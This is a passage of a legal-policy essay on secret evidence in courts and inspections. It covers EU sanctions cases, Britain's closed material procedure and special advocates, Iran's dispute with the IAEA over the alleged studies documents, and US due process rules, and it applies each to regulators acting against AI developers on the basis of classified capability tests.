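Abazi and Eckes argue that the article is unlawful because the court may rely on secret material without giving the person even a gist, which they say the European Court of Human Rights always requires. This overstates the Strasbourg rule, since Regner had lost his case the year before without receiving a gist. They also say that the person does not receive even a summary. The article does not guarantee one, but it names a summary as one way of meeting the need for a fair hearing. *Closed evidence in EU courts*, the journal article they drew on, makes the more careful claim that the procedure breaches the Convention where the court withholds even the essence of the evidence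 from the person.

Article 105 may be compatible with the earlier rulings if it covers only the proof. The Council would still have to give specific reasons for a sanction, as in Kadi's case, and the essence of the grounds, as in ZZ's. But if the Council's open reasons were vague and all the detail was in the secret file, the judges would have to choose between their own rules and what the higher court had said about fairness. Abazi and Eckes based their criticism on the wording of Article 105 and did not discuss a judgment that applied it.

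A regulator that only wanted to hide its test questions would probably have to use Article 103 instead, which covers other confidential material that the court has ordered a party to produce. The judges can then show the material to the other side in return for promises about how it will be used, or order a summary. Article 103 does not expressly let them base a judgment on something the other side has not seen in any form. This procedure suits a dispute over trade secrets quite well, because a company's lawyers could read the questions and promise not to pass them to the people who train its models.

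### Sanctions without secrets

The Council can avoid these difficulties by not using secret evidence. In January 2025 the European Court of Justice confirmed that the Council may base sanctions on open-source data, according to WorldECR's *Can the EU Council designate based on open-source data* (2025), which gives Wikipedia as an example. An excluded party can check an open source and point out its mistakes, so a weak open source may be fairer to that party than a strong secret one.

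An authority can also fail to tell a party the case against it when nothing in that case is secret. When the Council sanctioned MegaFon, a large Russian telecoms company, it said it did not have to notify the company of its reasons and evidence. It referred MegaFon to the general criterion, direct support for Russia's military and industrial complex. The General Court accepted this, holding that the Council could rely on a fact "presumed to be known to all", that a major Russian operator supports the war effort, and could produce evidence for the first time in court.

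MegaFon appealed. In September 2026 Advocate General Biondi, an independent adviser to the European Court of Justice, concluded that the EU had seriously breached the company's rights. Global Sanctions' *AG Biondi opinion in MegaFon* (2026) reports that he advised the judges to annul the sanctions themselves. His opinion does not bind the Court, which did not follow its adviser in the second Kadi case.

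If they do follow Biondi, it would matter to the largest AI developers, because a regulator could make the same kind of argument about them. It might say that everybody knows a leading company's newest model is dangerous, and cite the legal definition of a threshold as its reason. The company would then have to prepare its defence without knowing which capability the regulator meant or which test it relied on, even though none of this was classified.

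## 2011 to 2026: closed hearings in British civil courts and the evidence on how they work

In 2011 the UK Supreme Court refused to give judges the power to rely on secret evidence in ordinary damages claims. It left the decision to Parliament, which granted the power within two years. The EU's General Court gained a similar power in 2015 by changing its own rules.

### From Al Rawi to the 2013 Act

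The claimants in *Al Rawi* alleged that British intelligence agencies had played a part in their detention and mistreatment abroad. The government wanted to defend itself with closed material. A High Court judge thought the court could allow this, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The government settled the claims in 2010, but the appeal went ahead because the legal question was bound to come up again.

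The justices gave different reasons. According to *A limited case for the closed material procedure* (Lui, 2024), later courts have mostly followed Lord Dyson, who thought that a party's right to know and answer the evidence was too basic for judges to remove. He accepted that family cases were different because the child's welfare comes first, and that trade secret disputes were different because full disclosure could destroy what the case is meant to protect. Courts usually deal with trade secrets by letting a few named people on each side read the documents. A British regulator that only wanted to protect its test questions could ask for the same arrangement, and somebody on the developer's side would still see them.

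The government proposed legislation that October. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, sets out the government's reasoning in his review of the Act, the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). The government argued that because public interest immunity keeps secret documents out of a case, a government that needed them for its defence might have to settle a claim it could have beaten. The claimant might spend the money on terrorism, and the public would never learn whether the allegations were true. Ministers presented the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". They added that excluding documents could also hurt a claimant if those documents proved his case.

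The Act's rules on closed hearings took effect in June 2013. They cover civil cases in the High Court and the courts above it, but not criminal cases or inquests.

Suppose a company sues to overturn an order halting its AI model, and a minister wants to defend the order with a classified test report. The minister applies for a declaration that closed hearings may take place in the case. The company could also apply, and the judge can make the declaration without an application. Before considering the minister's application, the judge must be satisfied that the minister has considered claiming public interest immunity instead, though the minister does not have to make that claim.

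The judge must then find that two conditions are met. The first is that a party would have to disclose material that would damage national security if released, or would have to but for a rule such as public interest immunity. The second is that a declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice in the case. The company could not defeat the second condition by arguing that closed hearings are always unfair, because judges have held that this argument would undo the Act. Even if both conditions are met, the judge may refuse. Parliament added that discretion during the bill's passage, but no judge had used it by the time of Ouseley's review.

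Even after a declaration, the minister must ask the judge for permission to withhold documents, and the special advocate argues for disclosure. The judge cannot order a disclosure that would damage national security, however useful to the company, unless the right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights requires it. If the judge refuses permission, the minister may still withhold the document but may then have to stop relying on it or concede the point.

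The Convention might not guarantee the company a gist. Ouseley notes that judges have commonly found that the AF (No 3) minimum does not apply when the excluded party brought the claim. A company that sues to overturn an order is bringing a claim, although only because the state acted first.

### Bank Mellat and the closed session that added nothing

In October 2009 the Treasury forbade British financial firms to deal with Bank Mellat, the Iranian bank that later won the right to a gist in the Court of Appeal. The Treasury believed the bank had served customers involved in Iran's nuclear programme. It acted under a 2008 counter-terrorism law that had its own rules for closed hearings, so the case did not depend on the 2013 Act. The High Court upheld the order in an open judgment and a closed one, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

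When Bank Mellat appealed to the Supreme Court, the Treasury asked the justices to read the closed judgment. The 2008 law did not mention closed hearings in the Supreme Court. In Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013), a majority held that the Court could hold one, because it could not otherwise deal properly with an appeal against a partly secret decision. The justices sent the bank and its lawyers out and held a short closed session. Lord Neuberger, the Court's president, wrote that nothing in the closed judgment had affected their reasoning. He urged lawyers to think hard before asking an appeal court to look at closed material, and judges to put as much of their reasoning as possible in the open judgment.

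The bank won by a narrow majority, on grounds it could argue without knowing any secrets. The Treasury had not explained why it had cut off this bank while leaving other Iranian banks under milder controls. Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading judgment, found it irrational and disproportionate to single out one bank, because any Iranian bank might unknowingly have helped a customer pay for nuclear equipment. A larger majority held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order.

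An AI developer could use both arguments. If a regulator halted one company's model but left a rival's with similar public test scores on the market, the company could ask for an explanation without seeing the classified report. But the bank took more than three and a half years to win, and its victory does not help a party whose only possible defence is that the secret allegation is false.

### Technology firms and the National Security and Investment Act

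The closest British parallel to an order against an AI developer is an order under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo the purchase of a business on national security grounds. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), which covers the year to 24 June 2025 and also lists earlier cases, includes three firms that challenged such orders.

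| Firm | What the minister ordered | Government's application | Judge's declaration | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker | Sell most of a chip factory in Newport | February 2023 | None listed | Ongoing |
| LetterOne, an investment firm with Russian founders | Sell Upp, a broadband company | April 2023 | June 2023 | Lost in November 2024, then appealed |
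| FTDI Holding, a Chinese-owned company | Sell its stake in a Scottish chip designer | 12 December 2024 | 16 December 2024 | Ongoing |

A closed procedure can begin quickly. In FTDI's case, the judge made the declaration four days after the government applied, and by mid-January had ruled on a first request to withhold material. In LetterOne's case, the High Court dismissed the challenge 19 months after the government applied for a closed procedure, giving an open judgment and a closed one. LetterOne had already sold Upp by then. It was appealing without having read all the reasons why it lost, and its appeal had not yet involved a closed hearing.

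A court reviewing such an order usually asks whether the minister acted lawfully and reasonably on the information available, rather than deciding for itself whether the firm is dangerous. A developer in LetterOne's position might know from its own tests that the minister's information was wrong, but it would have to show that the minister should have realised this.

### What the official figures show

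The government must report to Parliament each year on closed hearings under the 2013 Act. Ouseley counted 54 applications in the first five years, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. The yearly number halved over the next couple of years, then rose. The Ministry of Justice's table lists 22 applications for the year to June 2024, but the true figure may be higher because finished cases drop off the list.

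In the year to June 2025 there were 13 applications. Judges made 16 declarations, seven of them on applications from earlier years, and revoked none. They gave five closed and six open judgments on the substance of cases.

All 13 applications came from the government. Eleven came from the Defence Secretary, in cases about Afghans seeking relocation to Britain for themselves or their relatives. In the debates on the bill, ministers had talked mostly about damages claims against the intelligence agencies. The official count lists FTDI's case under applications by "persons other than the Secretary of State", but the applicant was the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who is also a government minister.

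Few applications fail. Ouseley found a handful of refusals, for example where a judge thought a closed hearing was not yet necessary. He took this as a sign that the government applies only in proper cases, and noted that the secret evidence was central to the dispute in the open judgments he read. But the conditions are also easy to meet, because the government chooses which documents to show the judge when it applies and has to show only that some of its material is sensitive. We cannot tell from the number of successful applications which explanation matters more.

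The figures contain even less information about results. The latest table lists 62 cases and identifies the losing side in only one. In that case, Simone Higgins and Anthony Lee had sued the Northern Irish police for wrongful arrest, and a court dismissed their claims in spring 2025, nine years after the police applied for a closed procedure. Most other entries read "ongoing" or "concluded". Even a full list of winners would not show whether the hearings were fair, since a government that brought only strong cases would win most of them under any procedure.

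### What the special advocates and Ouseley reported

Parliament had required a review of the Act as soon as practicable after June 2018, but the government did not appoint Ouseley to carry it out until February 2021. The special advocates sent him a detailed account of their work that June and published it. The government let Ouseley share its submission with them only in confidence. It then let them publish their reply but not the submission, though it did not claim that anything in the submission was sensitive, as one of the advocates complained in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021).

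The special advocates' most important complaint for AI cases is about experts. They may call evidence, but they told Ouseley that this power was largely illusory, and they had used it in only one case under the Act. Tomkins reports that an experienced advocate made the same point in 2009. In an AI case, an independent specialist with a security clearance could look for flaws in a classified test report that a barrister would miss, but someone would have to find and pay that specialist.

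The advocates also said government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocate to propose what could be released. This delays cases, and an advocate then meets the excluded party knowing less than the rules allow. The government replied that advocates were increasingly using requests to contact their clients as a way of opening up closed material. Ouseley said he could not decide who was at fault.

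Before each appointment, the government runs a "taint check" to find out whether the advocate has seen secrets in an earlier case that they might accidentally reveal in the new one. The advocates told Ouseley that checks could take weeks and that the results seemed inconsistent. Ouseley thought the practice reasonable but wanted published guidance. The checks could be a serious obstacle in AI cases, because an advocate who had learned in one case how capability evaluations work might be barred from the next.

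Communication between advocates and their clients had become easier in some ways since 2005, when an advocate who wanted to ask his client a question had to show it to the opposing side. By 2021, a government team separate from the one fighting the case could clear some confidential messages. Advocates and the government's lawyers could also agree on other messages without going to the judge.

Ouseley concluded that the Act was working broadly as Parliament had intended. He found no sign that the government had used closed hearings to hide embarrassing facts that had nothing to do with national security. He found nothing in the open or closed judgments to suggest that judges applied a different standard of proof. But he called the lack of support for special advocates a significant defect, worst in Northern Ireland. He made 20 recommendations.

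His best evidence that closed hearings can help the excluded party is a case that the Campaign Against Arms Trade won in the Court of Appeal in 2019, challenging the government's decision to keep licensing exports of military equipment to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, and Ouseley thought the campaigners overcame that presumption only because the judges could read the closed material. Martin Chamberlain, the former special advocate who represented them, thought that without a closed hearing, public interest immunity would almost certainly have kept the material out and the claim would probably have failed.

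The damages claims are harder to interpret. The government had argued for the Act partly so that it could fight such claims, yet it took none of those in Ouseley's review to trial. Nearly all of them settled, often after the judge had decided what the government must disclose but before it disclosed anything. The advocates' arguments may have led the government to settle, in which case closed hearings were working well for claimants. Claimants may also have accepted poor offers because they could not judge the secret part of the case. The settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

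No claimant in these cases had given evidence in person. Ouseley thought one reason might be that a witness risks being contradicted by secret documents that he has no chance to explain. An engineer testifying about an AI model would face the same risk.

Ouseley could read the closed judgments, which gives his opinion more weight than that of critics who could not. His remit did not cover whether closed hearings should exist, and his method could not detect every kind of error. If a judge believed a false report because nobody at the hearing knew it was false, the closed judgment would still look sound.

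One way to find such errors would be to release old closed judgments once they are harmless and ask the losing parties what the judge got wrong. One respondent to Ouseley's call for evidence suggested reviewing the judgments about every ten years. Ouseley advised against publication because the parties might try to reopen their cases and because he thought the benefit would be small. His concern about reopened cases suggests that some losing parties might have useful points to make about the judgments. Even a private study of a few old cases, with the losing parties' help, would be better evidence of accuracy than anything available now.

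### The refusal of new work

Ouseley finished his review at the end of 2021, and the government published it in late 2022. The government had still not responded in April 2024, when 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until it dealt with the defects in the system. Sixteen of them were King's Counsel, the senior rank of barrister, according to the Law Gazette. Tomkins counted 54 advocates on the official list ten years earlier, so if the list was still about that size, nearly half of the advocates on it were refusing new appointments.

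Angus McCullough, who had acted as special advocate in Shamima Begum's appeal over her British citizenship, had stopped taking new cases the previous autumn. He distinguished the unfairness built into closed hearings from the extra unfairness caused by poor support. The advocates' refusal to take new cases is strong evidence of poor support, because the people who complained had seen the secret files and were turning down work. It is weaker evidence against closed hearings in principle, because the advocates were not asking the government to abolish them.

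The government responded on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. In the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024), it rejected four of the 20 recommendations and described at least three of the other 16, such as keeping records of which advocate had acted in which case, as already normal practice. It promised searchable databases of closed judgments, an office in Belfast, more training and several changes to court rules, but gave no dates for them.

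The government also refused to let special advocates attend mediation, the private talks in which most damages claims end. Ouseley saw a risk that government lawyers would hint at the strength of their secret evidence with nobody present to contradict them. The Ministry of Justice replied that mediation usually deals only with open matters, and that advocates might accidentally reveal secret information in an insecure room. The second point is reasonable, but Ouseley had suggested that advocates speak only to the government's side, which they could do in a secure room beforehand.

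In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) called the response profoundly disappointing and said he would return only when the government had carried out the review's recommendations.

The official record since then is thin. The annual report of June 2026 uses the more detailed case table that Ouseley had asked for and confirms that the courts have enough security-cleared staff. He had also wanted each annual report to explain which of the advocates' problems the government had solved, but this one does not, and it does not mention the databases or the Belfast office. It appeared a year after the period it covers, although Ouseley thought even six months was at the limit of what the Act allowed.

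Closed hearings continued after the refusal, since judges were still making declarations and giving closed judgments in 2025. The Ministry of Justice's table does not record who acted as special advocate or how long it took to appoint one, so it cannot show whether cases went ahead with less experienced advocates.

### Can closed hearings be justified?

The usual defence of closed hearings is that a court is more likely to reach the right answer if it sees all the evidence. Lui calls this the maximising argument and rejects it as incomplete, partly because the secret evidence may contain a mistake that only the excluded party could reveal. Another objection, which applies even if the result is correct, is that courts owe people the respect of hearing their side before deciding against them.

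Closed hearings can also shield ministers from criticism, and people have less reason to trust judgments they cannot read. Lui thinks a defence of closed hearings must answer all of these objections, and he defends them only when the secret material clearly helps the excluded party and the court could not otherwise consider it. Someone whose case the secret evidence supports has little need to rebut it, and leaving it out would only protect the government. The arms trade case fits these conditions well.

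JUSTICE, the law reform organisation, argued in a 2009 report for an end to reliance on secret evidence. It considered such evidence unreliable and unfair because the person best placed to correct it never sees it, and unnecessary because criminal courts try suspected terrorists without it. The claim that secret evidence is unnecessary is less convincing for the cases that the 2013 Act covers. A minister who has halted a company's model cannot prosecute the model instead, and leaving the evidence out might return a dangerous product to the market. The point about reliability applies equally to companies and detainees. The fairness argument is weaker for a company than for a man facing deportation, although the company's staff may lose their jobs because of an accusation that nobody will explain to them.

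Lui's limited defence would not cover most British practice. The government made every application in the latest year, presumably in most cases to protect or use its own evidence, and the Act does not limit closed evidence to material that helps the other side. Parliament could write a narrower rule for AI. Under it, a court could always use a secret test that cleared a model, but could use one that counted against the model only if the developer received a gist. This would meet much of JUSTICE's objection to unfairness. But a regulator would sometimes lose because it could not share even the gist of a sound test, and Parliament would have to decide whether to accept that for the most dangerous capabilities.

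## 2005 to 2015: Iran and the documents it was not given

No legislature can decide how secret evidence is treated in a dispute between states, as Parliament can for British courts. The closest precedent for a state accused of crossing an AI threshold is Iran's long dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Agency wanted Iran to explain a file of documents about suspected weapons research, and Iran complained that nobody would give it copies.

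In January 2005 the Agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he had no useful intelligence on Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), he urged countries that accused Iran of seeking a bomb, such as the United States and Israel, to share what they knew. "We cannot work on the basis of belief," he said. That year the Agency learned of such evidence from a member state.

### What the file contained and who supplied it

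The Agency called the file the "alleged studies documentation" and eventually described it as letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings amounting to over a thousand pages (IAEA, 2011). The documents concerned three projects. One, known as "green salt", was to make a uranium compound for a secret enrichment programme. Another tested high explosives and the fast detonators that an implosion bomb needs. The third redesigned the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to carry a new payload.

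The Agency's reports do not name the supplier. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, that all the documents but one came from the United States (Iran Watch, *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, 2008).

### What Iran saw in 2008

In August 2007 Iran and the Agency agreed on a plan for settling the open questions about Iran's nuclear programme. By the following February the Agency had dealt with six of them, and the main one left concerned the alleged studies. That spring the Agency showed Iran the documents as slides.

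Soltanieh told the Board that Iranian experts saw 86 pages and had three days to take notes. The Agency gave Iran a list of all the documents but no copies, because the United States would not allow copies. Soltanieh said that the agreed plan entitled Iran to receive the documents, and asked whether a state that supplies material may dictate how the Agency uses it. He also said that the Agency had shown Iran everything. The file was later more than a thousand pages long, so either it had grown since then or Iran had seen less than a tenth of it.

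The Agency did not dispute the main complaint. In the *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that June, ElBaradei said he was not authorised to give Iran copies, and that the Agency itself had received much of the material only in electronic form.

Iran replied in May with a 117-page presentation. It accepted that some of the people, places and organisations in the file were real but called the documents forgeries. Soltanieh said that the few official letters did not follow the defence ministry's format and that no page had a classification marking. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Iran complained that it could not prove forgery without copies and worried that a full answer would reveal secrets about its conventional missiles.

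The Agency said it regretted the lack of copies, but that the file was too detailed to ignore and Iran had admitted that parts of it were accurate. The admission proves little, since a competent forger would use real names. The Agency suggested that Iran mark which parts were true and which were invented, show inspectors the originals of some letters, and let them interview people named in the file and visit three workshops it described. It also offered to discuss how Iran could do this without exposing military secrets. By mid-September Iran had not provided any of the requested access.

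Iran therefore knew much more about the accusations than most of the detainees who had complained to the European Court of Human Rights. It had seen project names, drawings and dates, which would count as a generous gist in a British court. A gist is designed for a party that wants to offer an alibi. It helps much less when the party claims that a document is fake, because proving this may require the document itself, the file's history and a record of who handled it.

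In a November 2008 statement published by the IAEA, ElBaradei again asked the suppliers to let him share the documents. A leaked American cable, published by the news site Scoop, describes a briefing in Vienna late that year at which Cuba asked whether the supplier had changed its mind about copies. Herman Nackaerts, a senior inspector, said it had not, but stressed that Iran had also given no answers since September. The American who wrote the cable complained that Cuba and Iran were trying to put the onus on the United States.

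After press reports that the Agency was hiding information, the IAEA (2009) said that ElBaradei's reports to the Board included all the information that its staff had corroborated and the provider had authorised it to share with Iran. This works like a right to a gist, except that the accuser decides what the gist may contain. In September 2009, the IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) repeated that the Agency had "no concrete proof" of a past or present nuclear weapons programme in Iran.

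### The reports of 2011 and 2015

In November 2011, under ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, the Agency published its analysis in a long annex. Its staff had met with the supplying state several times, asked what forensic checks it had made on the documents, and sought more information about the underlying sources. More than ten other states had provided information, including financial and travel records. The Agency had also used satellite images and interviewed people involved, including a member of a smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology. It found the information "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had run a structured programme of work relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some activities might still be going on.

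An Iranian commentary on the report, Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, objected that the evidence was still an electronic file with no original. It argued that even if the documents were true, nobody could prove that they had anything to do with Iran.

The two sides made little progress until July 2015, when they agreed on a timetable for settling everything by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations, the Agency asked follow-up questions, and inspectors visited several places. The results are in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). Other information from member states, not the original file, had pointed to the explosives chamber in the last row of the table.

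| Allegation | Iran's answer | The Agency's assessment in December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Green salt project | The documents were forged | The design was technically flawed and worse than the process Iran already had in its declared programme; no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle |
| Fast detonators | They were for civilian and conventional military use | They had features relevant to a bomb, but other uses were growing |
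| New missile payload | The documents were forged | Two workshops existed and matched the file; no other new information |
| Chamber for explosive tests at the Parchin military site | The building had always stored chemicals for explosives | The evidence did not support this, but the chamber was no longer in the building |

The Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some further work later. It found that none of this work had gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. It had no credible indications of relevant activity after 2009. The Board adopted a resolution on the report that month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. The Agency did not rule on whether each document was genuine.

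Iran's blanket denial was therefore not believable, and its lack of copies was only part of the reason. It also gave poor answers to questions it could have answered well. When the Agency asked why it had developed the detonators, Iran said it wanted to prevent accidents and listed five, but the Agency found that the accidents did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator work. However, some of the suspicions were weaker than they had looked in 2011. The Agency had once measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium material at a laboratory than Iran had declared. In 2014 it decided that the amount in question was within the normal margin of error.

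### What a special advocate could have done

The best argument for a special advocate is that someone independent could have examined the documents for forgery. According to a critic's account published by the US news site Common Dreams (2009), the Agency's copy of one letter had handwritten notes naming people who appeared elsewhere as participants in the alleged studies. Iran produced the original, which had no notes. The notes may be innocent, or somebody may have added them to connect an ordinary business letter to a bomb. An advocate could have asked how the supplier got the copy and whether the handwriting matched anything else. Iran could not do this because it did not have the copy, and the Agency was less free to do it because it had to keep on good terms with the states that supplied its information.

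Checks like this can work. In 2003 the Agency showed that papers about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes, partly by comparing them with genuine letters from Niger's government.

An advocate could also have tested whether the sources were independent. The Agency gave weight to the consistency of information from more than ten states. But allied intelligence services share reports, so several of those states could have been repeating one source. The Agency's staff may well have checked this, but Iran had no way of knowing how thoroughly.

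Finally, an advocate could have challenged the inferences. In May 2008 the Agency could not show Iran any connection between the uranium work and the missile work, and without one the two projects looked much less like a bomb programme. It later saw documents that connected them. It also came to think, on its own, that one sign of work on a neutron source, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction, was weaker than it had believed. An advocate with a good physicist might have found such weaknesses sooner.

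Even a detailed accusation can contain a mistake that makes it hard to answer. In 2011 the Agency said that Iran had carried out a large explosives experiment in the region of Marivan. By 2015 it had decided that the experiment took place at a location called Marivan, not in the region. If Iranian officials had searched the region in good faith and found nothing, their denial would have been true but would not have answered the actual allegation. An advocate who could see the underlying report might have noticed the ambiguity.

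### Who would appoint, clear and listen to the advocate

The state whose secrets were at stake would have to grant or accept the advocate's security clearance, and Iran would have had little reason to trust a lawyer whom Washington had approved. One solution is a list of lawyers and scientists from neutral countries, from which either side could strike names, though this might leave the list empty. A mutual veto has some precedent, since the Agency already needs a state's consent to the inspectors it sends there.

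The supplying state would have to agree as well. It had answered the Agency's questions about forensics, so it could tolerate some outsiders knowing how it had checked the file. Letting one more person read the documents in a secure room is a much smaller step than giving Iran copies. But the state had little to gain, because the file was already putting pressure on Iran without an advocate. The Agency could have announced that it would give less weight to documents that no independent person had examined. Some suppliers would then have accepted an advocate, but others might have stopped sharing documents, a serious loss for an inspectorate that depends on tips.

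Finding a judge is the hardest problem. M's special advocate in Britain won because the Home Secretary had to hand over his documents and the Commission could overrule him. None of the bodies that dealt with Iran had both powers. The Agency's staff assessed the evidence, but they were also the investigators and could not make the United States disclose anything. The Board consists of governments, including the accuser's, and the United States also has a veto in the Security Council. In 2010 the Council reaffirmed that Iran had to provide "all sites, equipment, persons and documents" that the Agency requested, but nobody imposed a similar duty on the supplier of the documents.

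Unlike Fulmen and Bank Mellat, the Iranian state had no court to go to. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear questions on Iran unresolved* quotes Iran's objection that one member had accused another "without presentation of any document". A judge who treated the file as European judges treated the unproven allegations against Kadi would have rejected it in 2008, including its descriptions of two workshops, which inspectors later found to be accurate.

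An advocate without a judge could still write a report. If the advocate reported that the supplier could not explain where a key document came from, undecided governments would probably take notice. But the Board and the accuser could both ignore the report. Taking part would also be risky for Iran, because an advocate who found no forgery would make the file look stronger.

M's advocate had managed without his help, but Iran's advocate would have needed its help, because much of Iran's defence was that the work had an ordinary military purpose. To prove this, Iran would have had to tell the advocate about its conventional weapons before he read the file and contact became restricted. The advocate would then have held both sides' secrets. In 2015 Iran would not discuss its computer modelling of explosives even with the Agency, because the modelling had military uses, so it is unlikely to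 have told more to a lawyer with an American clearance.

An advocate could represent a state reasonably well on whether a document is genuine and whether the conclusion follows from it, since neither question depends much on the state's instructions. But the advocate could do little to establish what happened inside the country, which was most of what the Agency wanted to know.

### Inspection as the better answer

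Inspection can settle some disputes without anyone disclosing the source. The visits to the two workshops provided better evidence about the file than years of argument over its letterheads. Iran could also have used visits to prove its account, if that account was true. The Agency asked to see the workshops in August 2008, but Iran did not let inspectors in until October 2015.

Delay can ruin an inspection. The Agency first asked to visit the suspect building at Parchin in February 2012 and got in three and a half years later. By then, satellite pictures had shown work on the walls and roof, five other structures demolished, and soil scraped away over a wide area. Inspectors found no chamber, but new satellite pictures supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had been at the site in 2000. The inspectors' samples contained no trace of the chemicals that Iran said it had stored there.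 The Agency said that Iran's activities at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify effectively.

Inspection also does not avoid the argument about secret evidence, because inspectors need a reason to visit a particular building. In a later dispute Iran refused access to two places, and its representative told the Board that the requests rested on information that was neither public nor verifiable, as Crisis Group reports. An advocate might be most useful at this stage, because he could tell the Board whether the secret evidence justified a visit. That is a lower standard than proving a violation and does not need a full trial. The accused state would still have to let the inspectors in, though, and could refuse for political reasons. Reuters (2026) reported in January that, according to Iran's atomic chief, inspectors had visited only undamaged sites since the American and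 Israeli attacks of June 2025.

Inspectors might find it harder to check a document about past AI work. The workshops were still standing twelve years later, but a data centre that ran a forbidden training job in March may be doing something legal on the same chips in April. Retesting a model would help only if the state admitted having it. If the evidence were a leaked training log, a dispute between states might therefore depend even more on whether the log was genuine.

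### If the accused state can guess the source

A company that guesses who informed on it can sack or sue that person, but a state can arrest them, and a state with good intelligence services is much better at guessing. Iran could already have worked out from eighty-six pages of slides which offices had held those papers. It might have learned more from copies, which could show the marks of a particular photocopier or a version of a drawing that only four people had received. American officials therefore had a better reason to refuse copies than a British minister usually has, even if every document was genuine.

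Accounts of the source leaked anyway. American officials first said that the documents came from the laptop of an Iranian who had worked on the project, according to Common Dreams (2009). A later account from an American research institute that follows nuclear programmes suggested that the wife of an Iranian recruited by German intelligence had smuggled them out, and that her husband was later arrested. It is uncertain whether either account is true. If the second is, Iran may have known who the source was while the Agency was still protecting him. A judge could then have asked what secrecy was still achieving. The supplier would probably have refused to answer, because confirming the man's identity might endanger his relatives and warn other informants.

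Contact between the advocate and the accused would also be more dangerous if the accused were a capable state. The Canadian method of hiding an important question among harmless ones might work on a man trying to remember a weekend in May, but it would work much less well on a counterintelligence service that could compare every question with its own travel records and staff lists. The supplier would want to ban all contact after the advocate had read the file, or to approve each question itself.

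Some of the states most likely to train the most powerful AI models have the best intelligence services in the world. An advocate for one of them would probably be unable to ask it anything once he had seen the evidence. He could still look for forged documents, several reports that came from one source, and conclusions that went further than the evidence. The accused state might then do better to volunteer its own records to inspectors before anyone had to tell it which ones mattered.

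## The United States in 2026: secret AI thresholds and what accused companies were shown

An American company can sue its own government, whereas Iran had no court in which to contest secret evidence. In 2026 Anthropic won one case over a national security accusation and lost another. That June, shortly after President Trump ordered officials to set a secret threshold for the hacking ability of future models, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models for more than two weeks.

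### What American courts require

The main rule for accused companies comes from a terrorism case. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard a challenge from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group that the State Department had designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. The court found that the department had followed the statute but violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Before designating the group, the department had to notify it, disclose the unclassified material it planned to rely on, and let it answer at least in writing, unless the department could show a particular need for haste.

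The same court applied this reasoning in 2014 to Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms in Oregon. On 18 August 2026 it applied the rule to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Nine days later, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on all three cases in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

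The duty to disclose covers only unclassified material. The government can show classified evidence to the judge alone, with no special advocate to question it, much as Canada did in security certificate cases before 2008. Another federal appeals court softened this somewhat in 2012, holding that the Treasury should have considered giving an Islamic charity an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer read the evidence.

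An American company may therefore be better off than a British one if the file is unclassified, because it receives the documents rather than a gist. If the accusation appears only in the classified part, the American company may be worse off, since the D.C. Circuit's rule does not guarantee it a minimum level of disclosure.

A company can use the rule only if the government has taken something from it. Damage to its reputation isn't enough alone, but under the "stigma-plus" doctrine a company can qualify if it also lost a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that people had such a claim when officials posted their names as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. Hesai qualified because the label hurt its reputation and shut it out of certain government contracts. If officials privately concluded that an AI model could break into power stations but took no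 action, the developer would probably have no claim. It would have a much better claim if they announced the finding and stopped agencies from buying the model.

Judge Lin also noted that some foreign parties have no due process rights. A developer with no presence in the United States might therefore be unable to demand even the unclassified evidence, although an American finding against its model could drive away customers worldwide.

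### The threshold in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Federal Register text, it gave the Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The wording is unclear on whether the director decides only where the threshold lies or also which models have crossed it.

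The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so it decides what a developer learns about its own model. Suppose the secret tests used fifty computer systems and the threshold were thirty successful break-ins. A developer that knew its model had broken into thirty-one could ask whether two of those successes were scoring errors. If it knew only that the model was "covered", it could not tell whether the result was close.

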